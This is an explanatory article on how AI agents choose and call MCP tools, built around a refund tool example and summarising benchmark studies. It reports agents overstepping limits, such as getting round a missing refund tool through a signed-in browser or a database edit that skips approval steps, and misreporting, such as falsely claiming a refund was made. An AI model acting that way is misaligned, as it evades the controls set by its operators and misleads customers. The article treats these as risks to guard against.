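| Web search, GLM-4.5 | 27.3% | 18.2% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

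No set of components was best in every domain. In finance, the purpose and guidelines alone worked better than the full description. Hasan and colleagues found that one stock-price tool's guidelines explained how to set the dates, but its limitations included a muddled sentence about a "contradiction" that the model was supposed to resolve. GPT-4.1 mini had written that sentence, so automatic rewriting can introduce new defects.

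Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference, which agrees with Anthropic's advice to give them low priority. But small tests can easily miss real differences. The finance area has about 40 tasks, so the ten-point gap between the full text and the shorter one is about four tasks. In 3D design, the gap between 21.1% and 26.3% is a single task. A shorter description may work as well as a long one, but a developer can't tell from these results which components to cut.

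These results come from the first version of the paper, dated 16 February. Hasan and colleagues revised it on 31 May, according to MCP Playground Online's *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, which gives the same numbers of tools and servers.

### Being chosen and finishing the task

An improved description more than tripled a tool's share of calls in Wang and colleagues' contest, but full rewriting added only about six points to the success rate in Hasan and colleagues' benchmark. The two results don't conflict, because they measure different things. The chance that an agent completes a task can be written as a product:

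P(success) = P(right tool) · P(correct call | right tool) · P(rest succeeds | correct call)

Suppose the shop's agent picks the right refund tool in 90% of cases, fills in the arguments correctly in 80% of those, and completes the rest of the task in half of the cases where both are right. It then succeeds 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 36% of the time. Perfect tool selection would raise this to only 40%. A description that also prevented every mistake in the arguments would raise it to 50%, and the remaining failures would depend on the model and the task.

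All five servers in the contest could do the job, so the gain went to the provider, not the user. In the benchmark, every description improved at once, so no provider gained an advantage and the result reflects what users get. The 72% from the contest therefore matters to a payments company that wants more business, while the 5.85 points from the benchmark matter more to the shop's owner.

For `adj_create`, the two interests coincide because no other tool can correctly refund the duplicate charge on order 4417. If the agent chooses another tool or none, both the company and the customer lose.

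### A better description of `adj_create`

Here is a version of the refund tool's definition that covers the six components:

```json
{
  "name": "adj_create",
  "description": "Refunds all or part of one card charge to the customer's card and returns a refund number and status. Use it for a duplicate charge, an overcharge or returned goods. First look up the charges on the order to find the one to refund. This tool does not cancel the order or stop a delivery. It cannot refund more than the customer paid, or a charge more than 180 days old. Example: to refund a duplicate charge of $38.50, send txn_ref \"ch_90412\", amt 3850 and rsn_cd \"DUP\".",
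  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "txn_ref": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Number of the charge to refund. Starts with ch_. Not the order number."
      },
      "amt": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Amount to refund, in US cents. 3850 means $38.50."
      },
      "rsn_cd": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["DUP", "OVR", "RTN"],
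        "description": "DUP for a duplicate charge, OVR for an overcharge, RTN for returned goods."
      }
    },
    "required": ["txn_ref", "amt"]
  }
}
```

The first sentence, which gives the tool's purpose, replaces "Creates adj record". It uses the customer's word, "refund", instead of the company's internal term, and describes what the call returns.

**Guidelines.** The next two sentences list the situations for using the tool and include an instruction to look up the charges first. The payments company can't name the shop's `get_order` tool here because it doesn't know which other tools each customer's agent has. With the phrase "duplicate charge" added, a keyword search for "refund duplicate charge" now matches all three words.

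**Limitations.** Stating that the tool doesn't cancel the order helps a model tell it apart from `cancel_order`. The shop should also warn in the description of `cancel_order` that it refunds every charge on the order, because otherwise both tools still appear to return the customer's money.

The **parameter explanation** sits in the schema, next to the fields it explains. An agent can now tell that `txn_ref` is a charge number and that $38.50 is written as 3850. The `enum` line lists the only codes that `rsn_cd` accepts, so software can reject any others before the call goes out.

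Given the ablation, the example is the first part of a tool description to cut if space is short, since the schema already shows how to write each value.

**Length and completeness.** The description has six sentences, enough to cover the other five components, but it leaves out whether a repeated call would refund the customer twice. Wang and colleagues found 773 cases of undocumented side effects, one of their 18 types of defect.

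The payments company keeps the name `adj_create` because the shop's instructions and other customers' programs may already refer to it, and a new name would break them. The company can fix the description without requiring changes to either.

The new text adds roughly 200 tokens to the definition. That is negligible for one tool, but the same increase across all 200 of the shop's tools would add 40,000 tokens. Better descriptions therefore increase the need for tool search, although they should also make search work better.

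The shop doesn't have to wait for the payments company to change its descriptions. Hasan and colleagues built a "tool description router", which replaces a server's descriptions with the user's own before the model reads them. The shop could use one to give its agent the new text, but it would then have to check that text whenever the payments company changed the tool, because an outdated description could mislead the agent just as badly.

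### Generating better descriptions automatically

Few companies will rewrite hundreds of descriptions by hand. In *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*, Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues present an IBM Research system that automates the work from an OpenAPI file. For each operation, a language model reads its web path, identifier, parameters and any constraints on the parameters' values. The model then writes descriptions of the operation and its parameters, along with sample values, and the system adds these to the tool definition.

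Agarwal and colleagues tested each addition on 42 operations from Salesloft, a sales platform, and 86 from Kubernetes, a system for managing software on groups of computers. The Salesloft tools were easy to tell apart, and all three open models chose correctly at least 96% of the time even with the original text. Kubernetes has many similar operations, and results varied by model. Llama 70B rose from 90.3% to 93.2% with better tool descriptions. Granite 8B, the smallest model, fell from 71.8% to 59.2%, and the further additions raised it only to 65.3%. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the extra text confuses small models.

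The richer definitions helped more with arguments. On Kubernetes, the share of parameters that Llama 70B filled with wrong or invented values fell from 19.1% to 12.0% once the definitions included parameter descriptions and sample values. But some errors come from the model, and better descriptions won't fix them. Llama 405B, although larger, kept writing numbers and structured objects as plain text, and on Salesloft it left out more than a third of the parameters with every version of the definitions.

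Better descriptions of the Kubernetes tools and their parameters also improved search. The right tool appeared among the first three results for 81.7% of requests, up from 71.3%. Among the first 20 results, the gain was only about one point, from 97.0% to 98.2%, so a good description matters most when the agent receives a very short list.

In an internal IBM test with 46 IT support tools and 600 requests, the generated descriptions improved correct tool selection and use by 27% over descriptions that only repeated the tool's name. The generated descriptions did about as well as ones that developers had carefully written and tested. IBM was testing its own product, but the name-only descriptions are a fair stand-in for `adj_create`.

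Such a system can only work with what the file contains. From the path `/v2/adjustments`, the identifier `adj_create` and a field called `amt`, a model might write "Creates an adjustment for a transaction", which reads well but doesn't mention refunds. If it described an adjustment as an extra charge, the new description would be worse than the old one. Somebody who knows the payments system would have to check the text, or the model would need evidence of what the tool does.

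### Learning from failed calls

Such evidence can come from traces, which record the user's request, the agent's calls and the results from past runs. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026), an agent works through invented requests that need several tools, and the method keeps traces of both its successes and its failures, such as a wrong tool, an invalid argument or a task abandoned too early. A first draft of each description follows general guidelines, and a second adds rules based on what went wrong. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) also revises documentation from traces, one field at a time, and checks that each edit doesn't break something that worked before.

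*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, all at Netflix, 2026) compared editing only the tools' descriptions with editing both the descriptions and the code. Claude Opus 4.7 searched past traces for recurring failures and revised the tools accordingly. GPT-4.1 then used the revised tools on simulated customer-service tasks that were not in the traces, attempting each task 30 times.

| Area | Original tools | Descriptions edited | Descriptions and code edited |
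|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

Only the rise to 36.8% in telecom was statistically significant. Editing the descriptions alone brought no clear gain in any area and roughly doubled or tripled the cost of each conversation. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the higher costs partly to longer tool files and partly to differences in how often providers could apply the discount for repeated text. The comparison slightly disadvantages description editing, because Claude had to look for the traces in files in the descriptions-only test but received excerpts from the start in the full version.

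Still, changes to code might achieve more, because a description can only help before a call, while the code determines what the agent learns afterwards. In telecom, one tool reported how much data a customer had used and the plan's limit, so the agent had to work out whether any remained. An edited version also returned the remaining amount. Similarly, the payments company could make `adj_create` return how much of a charge the shop can still refund.

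The gains may also depend on the agent. When Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the process with traces from five models and tested the new tools on the same five, the average success rate rose by 1.7 points on airline tasks and 2.6 on retail tasks, and fell by 0.8 on telecom tasks. None of the changes was significant. A provider that serves many different agents can therefore expect smaller gains than the best figures in the table.

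Description edits did better on three MCP servers that Netflix employees use every day. With the edited descriptions, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash made 24% to 33% fewer tool calls for the same requests, and its sessions cost less. On one server, it completed 8 of 11 tasks instead of 6. On the other two, it completed as many tasks as before, but another model scored its answers slightly lower on one and eight points lower on the other. The samples are tiny, with 5 to 11 tasks per server.

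Agents usually took more steps after Hasan and colleagues rewrote tool descriptions, but made fewer calls after Netflix's system did. One possible reason is that Hasan and colleagues filled in every component of every description, whereas Netflix's system edited only where traces showed a problem. A warning about a common mistake can save an agent several failed attempts, but general advice may just give it more to try. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the models and tasks also differed.

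Netflix had the tools and full records of the agents that used them, whereas the payments company has only its own record of calls. The company could spot a run of suspiciously small refunds in that record if agents entered 38 instead of 3850. But it would need the shop's traces to learn from requests that never led to a call.

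## What agents do when no suitable tool is visible

Suppose the shop's agent looks for a way to refund the duplicate charge on order 4417 and sees nothing that looks like a refund tool. `adj_create` may not be on its list, or the description "Creates adj record" may hide what the tool does. The agent still has to respond, and it has five main options:

- *Tell the user*: it explains that it can't issue refunds and suggests who can.
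- *Answer without a tool*: it replies from what the model learned in training, or claims to have made the refund.
- *Invent a tool*: it writes a call to `create_refund`, which doesn't exist.
- *Use a near match*: it calls `cancel_order`.
- *Fall back on a general tool*: it uses a browser or a command line to look for another way to return the money.

### How often agents stop

Researchers can test this by taking a task that agents can do and removing the tool it depends on. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solve tasks from four existing benchmarks. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools that the successful runs used, the critical tools C are those that appear in all of them, and the new tool list T′ is the old list T without them:

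C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

T′ = T \ C

This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked 283 of them and confirmed that about 95% of those had become impossible. The nine models in the main test had instructions to judge first whether a task was feasible, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The table shows how often some of the models carried on anyway. The right-hand column covers 107 simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, which are the closest to the refund example.

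| Model | All four benchmarks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.5 also used more tokens when it carried on, about 6,000 compared with 1,300 when it stopped. But the measure is strict. A model that listed outside services the user could try, without giving the stop signal, apparently counted as carrying on, even though that reply might be helpful at the shop.

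Qwen3.5-122B carried on with impossible tasks in 57.8% of cases when it worked alone, but in only 2.6% when it planned the task and GPT-OSS-120B executed the plan. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before either model calls a tool, so it notices sooner if one is missing. However, a planner that gave up too easily would also score well on impossible tasks.

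*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with pairs of tasks that differ by one change, which means the agent should decline the second task or ask about it. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always refuses gets 0% and one that acts at random gets at most 25%. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. These scores are averages across eight kinds of problem, only one of which is a missing tool. Others include conflicting instructions and tools that fail.

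In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary tool and asked models to plan tasks without executing them. GPT-5 correctly refused 75% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. The six open models refused between 2% and 38% of the time. Claude wasn't simply unwilling to refuse, since it refused 72% of tasks with contradictory requirements. A model can find a contradiction in the prompt itself, but it can notice a missing tool only by comparing what the task needs with the tools listed.

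### Answers and claims without a tool

When agents carry on, they often skip tools. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 runs that they had counted as completing an impossible task, and 91 gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. For every model, the number of runs they counted as completions equals the number that carried on, so it's unclear how many of the answers were correct.

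An agent without a refund tool can't use memorised information to refund order 4417, but it may falsely claim to have made the refund. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors in agents' answers, uses the label "Missing Tool" for answers that claim an action no available tool can perform, such as booking a table or sending a message. If the agent writes "I've refunded your $38.50", the customer has no reason to ask anyone else. The shop can catch the error by checking its records for a successful refund call, but only if somebody has built that check.

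Models may also answer from memory when a suitable tool is available. In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave six models 160 requests that needed current or obscure information, such as today's weather, along with tools to find it. Without being told to use a tool, GPT-4 called an appropriate one for 10% of requests and Claude-4 for 38%. After a second message from the user, the rates rose to 34% and 86%. Llama-4 called one every time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results show that answering without a tool doesn't prove that the right one was missing.

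### Invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that called for 296 tools, such as a request for the current time in a particular village, but gave the model no tools. They then repeated the test with one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. In the table, "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning first.

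| Model | No tools | One irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The two Qwen3 models rarely made this mistake when the tool list was empty, but they made it in a third to more than half of cases when the list contained a single irrelevant tool. Agents in real use nearly always have some tools, so the right-hand column is closer to their situation. Both models are small, though, and leading models may make the mistake much less often.

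Training a model to reason can make this worse. When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to use tools and reason before each call, its error rate with no tools available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%. Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the error rate. The model trained to reason got better at using tools, scoring 23.5% instead of 13.6% on a separate test of tool calls, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

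Cheng and colleagues found a different pattern in newer models. Reasoning made two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models 14.6 percentage points less likely to continue with an impossible task, but made the largest one about five points more likely to do so. Their instructions asked the models to judge first whether the task was feasible, which may have made the reasoning more useful.

Invented calls are fairly easy to stop. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking every call against the registry of tools the agent's software already keeps. The check would reject a call to `wipe_disk` if only `delete_file` exists, or a money transfer with an "override" field that the schema doesn't contain. It would let `cancel_order` through, because that tool is in the registry, and it can't catch a false claim in the final answer, because there is no call to check.

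Developers can also learn from rejected calls. If the shop's log contains repeated attempts to call `create_refund`, the developer can see that customers want refunds and that the agent hasn't recognised `adj_create` as the way to make them.

### Near matches

A near match can be a sensible choice. If one weather service is down, another will usually do. Sun and colleagues tested 12 models on 300 cases in which a tool returned an error and a suitable substitute was available. GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76.3% of cases, used some other tool in 17.3% and retried the broken one in 5.7%. It never refused, and no model refused in more than 2% of cases.

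That persistence is harmful if the only alternative is `cancel_order`. An agent may notice a bad choice afterwards and correct it. In Anand and Chattaraj's experiments with decoy tools, Claude Opus 4.8 went on to call a correct tool in 82% of the tasks where it had called a decoy, though there were only 11 such tasks. The figure was 55% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. Runs that recovered succeeded about half the time, compared with roughly one in six of those that didn't. But a correct tool was always available in those experiments. With no refund tool in view, the agent has nothing better to switch to, so it would have to recognise that it should stop.

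### When tools lower accuracy

Showing agents more tools does not always help them. Song and colleagues found in August 2025 that access to MCP tools lowered the accuracy of the six models they tested by an average of 9.5%. They compared results with and without tools on 25 datasets of everyday knowledge, exam questions and programming exercises. The tools mostly searched for information on the web or in sources such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow.

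The 9.5% is a relative decline, so a score of 80% would fall to about 72%. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on everyday knowledge, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on programming, but GPT-4 improved slightly on reasoning and programming. Not all of the percentages follow from the published scores. For Mistral-3, the paper gives a decline of 22.2% in programming, although neither of the two scores it is based on fell by more than about 17%.

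The prompts also told the models to use tools, and Song and colleagues counted only the runs in which the models did. Many of the problems were ones the models could already solve, so the search results may mainly have distracted them. The search results also increased the length of the input by a factor of between 3.25 and 236.5. The result shows that a tool can do harm when the model doesn't need it. It doesn't show that a refund tool would make an agent worse at refunds, since the agent can't make refunds without one.

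Irrelevant tools can also make planning less accurate. Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that resembled the useful ones but didn't help with the task. When GPT-5 had to write a complete plan in advance, the share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. When it planned one step at a time and saw the results so far, the share fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. So the shop's developer would do better to describe the existing refund tool clearly than to add a dozen loosely related ones.

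### Learning an undocumented tool by trying it

An agent with a browser or a command line could find out what `adj_create` does by searching the payments company's website for "adj record" or reading the source code of a program that uses the API. Cheng and colleagues used only tasks with a fixed list of tools because an agent with open access might work around a missing tool. Their results therefore don't show how often agents do so.

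The agent could also call the tool and see what happens. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested this by hiding the documentation of simple functions, such as one that calculates the area of a polygon. After each attempt at a task, a second model read the record of calls and results and rewrote the tools' descriptions. The agent kept trying until the descriptions stopped changing.

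When GPT-5 could see the functions' real descriptions but not their parameters, it at first completed no tasks because it kept calling the functions without arguments. After an average of 2.7 rounds of rewriting, it completed 86%, compared with 95% with full documentation. When the functions had random names and no descriptions, it completed 80% after 3.4 rounds. The exploration took roughly 230,000 tokens for the whole test. An older method that tried out each tool separately used about 1.7 million tokens and completed 44%.

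Some tools were harder to learn. GPT-5 was asked to choose among four chess programs, each designed for a different stage of the game. It picked the best one 23.5% of the time at first, 40.1% after practice, and 64.4% with full documentation. An agent can tell from a single result whether a function needs a number, but it may need many games to tell which chess program is better in the endgame.

*ScrambleToolBench* tests newer models on a larger set of tools. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and checking networks. Every tool had a random name like `fn_3d8a`, and the fields in its results had meaningless labels. A model could learn which arguments a tool took only from the error message after a wrong call. Each run had five tasks of up to 100 steps each and counted as complete only if the model solved all five.

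With normal names, the models completed 93% of runs on average. With scrambled names, the average fell to 32%, although Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash still completed every run. GPT-5.4 completed 10%, and GPT-5.4 Mini completed none. Successful runs with scrambled names took three to five times as many actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 81 instead of 25, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 116 instead of 26.

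What the models had learned was easily upset by change. In one version, seven of the 28 names switched places between tasks. Suppose `fn_a` used to read files but now checks the network, which was previously the job of `fn_b`. The network tool has left `fn_b`, so something else must be there now, and `fn_b` is the best name to try next. Following this chain finds a lost tool in at most six extra calls. Each task needs four tools, so the expected cost of a change is:

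(1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4)) · 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. The part in brackets is the chance, about 71%, that at least one of the four has moved.

The models rarely used this shortcut. Compared with runs without changes, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 19 more actions per change (78 over four changes), and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 18. Part of the difference may be because the shortcut requires knowing all 28 tools, and neither model had tried them all. In the hardest version, where tools also failed at random and some tasks had a time limit, the average completion rate fell to 3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed no runs.

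So the best current models can learn a poorly described interface by trial and error if it is stable and they have enough attempts. But in both experiments the agent couldn't do the tasks without the undocumented tools, so the results don't show whether an agent would bother to learn them when an easier response is available. The shop's agent can always apologise to the customer or call `cancel_order`, and the words "Creates adj record" give it little reason to investigate.

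Trial and error was also safe in these experiments because the scrambled tools only looked things up. `adj_create` moves money, so an agent that tries 38 and then 3850 to find out whether the amount is in dollars or cents may make two refunds in the process. The payments company could offer a test account for such trials, as many developers would expect, or explain the field in one sentence.

### Obscurity and access control

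The payments company's server controls access to `adj_create` by checking who is calling, whether their credentials cover refunds and whether the amount is within their limit. Leaving the tool undescribed protects it only while the caller doesn't know what it does, and the experiment with scrambled names suggests that this protection is getting weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 45% of those runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all of them.

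An agent can't easily tell a badly described tool from one that the server hides because the agent lacks permission. An agent looking for a refund tool, for example, may find none in either case. If it tries to work around every missing tool, it may bypass a restriction that somebody set on purpose.

The alternative route may have fewer checks than the intended one. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $50 through `adj_create`, and a person approves each call. If the agent doesn't recognise it as the refund tool but has a browser where an employee is signed in to the payments company's website, it could make the refund there, under the employee's higher limit and without the approval step. With a command line, it might mark the order "refunded" in the shop's database, so that the records show a refund the customer never received. Agents sometimes reach material they shouldn't. In June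 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

The shop can reduce the risk by giving the agent its own credentials, with the same refund limit on every route, and by keeping employees' accounts out of the agent's browser. A clear description of `adj_create` makes the intended route easier to find. The agent also needs a fallback for requests it can't handle, such as a tool that passes the conversation to a member of staff, and that tool's description should mention refunds.

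## How agents fill in arguments and chain calls

Suppose the payments company has published the better description, so the shop's agent recognises `adj_create` as the refund tool. The agent still has to write the arguments, the values that go into the fields of a call. The customer's message doesn't contain the most important one, the number of the duplicate charge, so the agent has to make other calls first.

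### Where the arguments come from

An agent usually gets an argument's value from the user's request, the result of an earlier call or the parameter's description. The table shows this for order 4417. `txn_list` is the payments company's tool for listing charges, and `send_email` belongs to the shop.

| Call | Argument | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | `order_id` | 4417 | The customer's message |
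| `txn_list` | `pay_ref` | P-20871 | The result of `get_order` |
| `adj_create` | `txn_ref` | ch_90412 | The result of `txn_list` |
| `adj_create` | `amt` | 3850 | The result of `txn_list`, converted to cents |
| `adj_create` | `rsn_cd` | DUP | The customer's complaint, matched to a code in the parameter's description |
| `send_email` | `to` | The customer's address | The result of `get_order` |

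Software can check an argument's form against the schema, but not its meaning. The text "4417" passes the schema check for `txn_ref` even though it is an order number, not a charge number. If no source supplies a value, the agent can ask the user, leave the field out if it is optional, or guess.

A gap in a description can also make an agent choose a poor value that causes no error. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with a finance assistant that uses a popular server for Yahoo Finance. The server's `get_historical_stock_prices` tool has a `period` parameter that accepts values such as `1mo`, `1y` and `max`. The description includes the option to "use start and end" instead, but it doesn't define parameters with those names or give a date format.

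The assistant works well until users ask questions like "What happened around last March?" The model can't determine how to request a range of dates, so it falls back on `period` and often picks a value that covers several years. The tool returns all of those prices, and the model has to read them to find a few weeks in March. Responses become slower and more expensive, but no call fails, so the team discovers the cause only by reading the logs.

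The team then switches to a modified copy of the server, whose description lists `start_date` and `end_date` with the format `yyyy-mm-dd`. The model now requests only the relevant weeks. Hasan and colleagues present this as a scenario, without measurements. The new description also drops `period`, so part of the improvement may come from removing that easy but wasteful option.

Some conventions are hard to express in a schema. Anthropic gives the example of a tool that creates support tickets and requires only a title. The schema allows any text as a due date, so "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are equally valid, and it doesn't specify whether a user ID looks like "12345" or "USR-12345". It also can't express that urgent tickets should include contact details but routine ones don't need them.

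Anthropic's remedy is to add sample calls to the definition in a field called `input_examples`. Three samples are enough here: an urgent bug with every field filled in, a feature request with a few, and an internal task with only a title. In Anthropic's internal tests, examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%, but the company did not publish the tasks or name the model.

Anthropic found that gain when testing complex parameters. Hasan and colleagues' ablation, in which removing examples made no significant difference, measured whole tasks with all kinds of tools, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic recommends examples mainly for nested structures and tools with many optional fields. `adj_create` has three simple fields, so one sentence about each should be enough.

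### The refund as a chain

In the first version of the refund example, `get_order` returned the charges along with the order. Many shops store only a payment reference in their own database, and the refund then takes five steps:

1. Find the order.
2. List its charges.
3. Identify the duplicate.
4. Refund it.
5. Notify the customer.

The third step needs no tool, because the model compares the charges itself. The arrows below show which values each step needs from earlier ones:

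```
customer's message
      |
      | order number
      v
  get_order ------------- email address ----------+
      |                                           |
      | payment reference                         |
      v                                           |
  txn_list                                        |
      |                                           |
      | charge numbers, amounts, times            |
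      v                                           |
  model compares the charges                      |
      |                                           |
      | number and amount of the duplicate        |
      v                                           v
  adj_create ---- refund number, status ---> send_email
```

*MCPGen* (2026), a benchmark for building such workflows, distinguishes data-flow edges, which carry a value from one step to another, from control-flow edges, which determine whether and when a step runs. All the arrows in the diagram carry data, but the last one should also control whether the next step runs, because the agent should announce a refund only if `adj_create` reports success.

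MCP doesn't move any of these values by itself. Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi (2026) point out in *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* that the protocol isolates servers from one another, so only the host, the application that contains the agent, can connect them. If the host uses a language model for this, the model has to copy the payment reference from the shop's result into the call to the payments company, and each call requires another run of the model.

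The chain breaks easily where a result has no description. `txn_list` might return this:

```json
[
  { "id": "ch_90411", "ref": "A7731", "amt": 38.5, "st": 2, "ts": 1791276012 },
  { "id": "ch_90412", "ref": "A7732", "amt": 38.5, "st": 1, "ts": 1791276023 }
]
```

The agent needs a value for `txn_ref`, but the field with the most similar name, `ref`, is the wrong one. The improved description of `adj_create` prevents this mistake by stating that charge numbers start with `ch_`. It also states that `amt` is in cents, but the agent still has to notice that `txn_list` gives the amount in dollars.

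Nothing explains what `st` means. If both 1 and 2 mean that the customer has paid, a refund is right. If 1 means that the bank has only set the money aside, there is nothing to refund yet, and the second charge may disappear on its own. The agent has to guess unless the tool's description or its optional `outputSchema` explains the codes, and Wang and colleagues found that many descriptions leave out return values.

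Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) at IBM describe a similar chain in *VAKRA*, a benchmark discussed below. A customer complains about a late order. The agent has to find the right customer record, take a tracking identifier from the carrier's documents and pass it to a logistics API that uses a different name for it. The agent then has to work out the compensation from the refund policy. Naik and colleagues examined failed runs on their benchmark and found that most problems arose in steps such as matching names between systems, not in the mechanics of calling a tool.

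### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a task succeeds only if all n steps are right. If the steps are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = p · p · … · p = pⁿ

If an agent has probability p = 0.95 of getting each step right, its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so it fails at almost two thirds of such tasks.

Agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes. If r is the share of errors they repair, a step ends well either because it was right at once or because it was wrong and the agent fixed it:

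p′ = p + (1 − p) · r

If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, p′ = 0.95 + 0.05 · 0.8 = 0.99, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

| Steps | No repairs (p = 0.95) | 80% of errors repaired (p′ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

The refund has five steps, so repairs would raise its chance of success from 77% to 95%.

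These figures assume that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the other steps and whatever the task is. In practice, tasks differ. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with p = 1, and the other half are hard, with p = 0.9. The average is still 0.95, but the chance of completing 20 steps is now

½ · 1²⁰ + ½ · 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.56

instead of 0.36. When errors cluster in certain tasks, more tasks get through without any. On the other hand, p may fall during a long task as results fill up the context window, which makes the formula too optimistic.

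The share of repaired errors also varies, because an agent can repair only what it notices. If it sends the order number as `txn_ref`, the payments server rejects the call and the agent can try again. But if it sends 38 as `amt`, the server refunds 38 cents and reports success. The payments company could make this mistake easier to spot by returning "Refunded $0.38 of $38.50" instead of a bare success code. A clear result can therefore raise r, just as a clear parameter description raises p.

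In tests, longer chains do fail more often, but errors aren't independent. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if a model succeeded in all three of its attempts. On average, the models solved 39% of tasks needing one or two tools, 23% of those needing three or four, and 13% of those needing five or more.

This decline is slower than the formula predicts. If a typical short chain has 1.5 tools and a typical medium one has 3.5, a constant chance of success per tool would lower the success rate from 39% to about 11%, but it fell only to 23%. This is probably because some tasks are much harder than others and some models are much weaker.

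The repeated attempts are even clearer evidence, because the strongest models mostly failed at the same tasks each time. The best model solved 51% of the tasks in all three attempts. If its attempts had been independent, it would have needed to succeed about 80% of the time, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. But the strongest models' success rate for single attempts was only seven or eight points higher than for all three, or just under 60%. Running the agent again therefore wouldn't rescue many of the failed tasks.

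### Writing a program that makes the calls

An agent can also write a short program that makes several calls, instead of reading each result before it makes the next call. Anthropic calls this programmatic tool calling. For the refund, the program might look like this:

```python
order = get_order(order_id="4417")
charges = txn_list(pay_ref=order["pay_ref"])

for first, second in zip(charges, charges[1:]):
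    if first["amt"] == second["amt"]:
        adj_create(txn_ref=second["id"],
                   amt=round(second["amt"] * 100),
                   rsn_cd="DUP")
        send_email(to=order["email"],
                   text="We have refunded your duplicate charge.")
```

In Anthropic's version, the program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems. The program pauses at each tool call while the developer's software carries it out. The result goes back to the program, and the model receives only what the program prints at the end.

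Calling tools from a program saves the model the most reading when the tools return a lot of data. Anthropic gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. If the model called the tools separately, it would have to read more than 2,000 expense items and add them up. A program can do the adding and return only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent.

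In Anthropic's internal tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of finding internal information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a general benchmark. These figures date from November 2025, and Anthropic didn't give details of the tasks.

The refund involves little data, so a program would save only a few runs of the model. Using a program also makes undescribed results more dangerous. An agent that calls `txn_list` directly can look at the two charges and wonder what `st` means. The model had to finish the program above before seeing any charges, so it had to know in advance that the charge number is in `id` and the amount is in dollars. The program ignores `st` and sends the email without checking whether the refund succeeded. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers to document return formats,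 including the fields, units and possible status values.

### When a program works better

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary tool calls with programs that call the tools, testing 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Eleven models did at least as well with programs. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, gained 10.6 percentage points each. The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, lost between 20 and 27 points, mainly because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python couldn't run.

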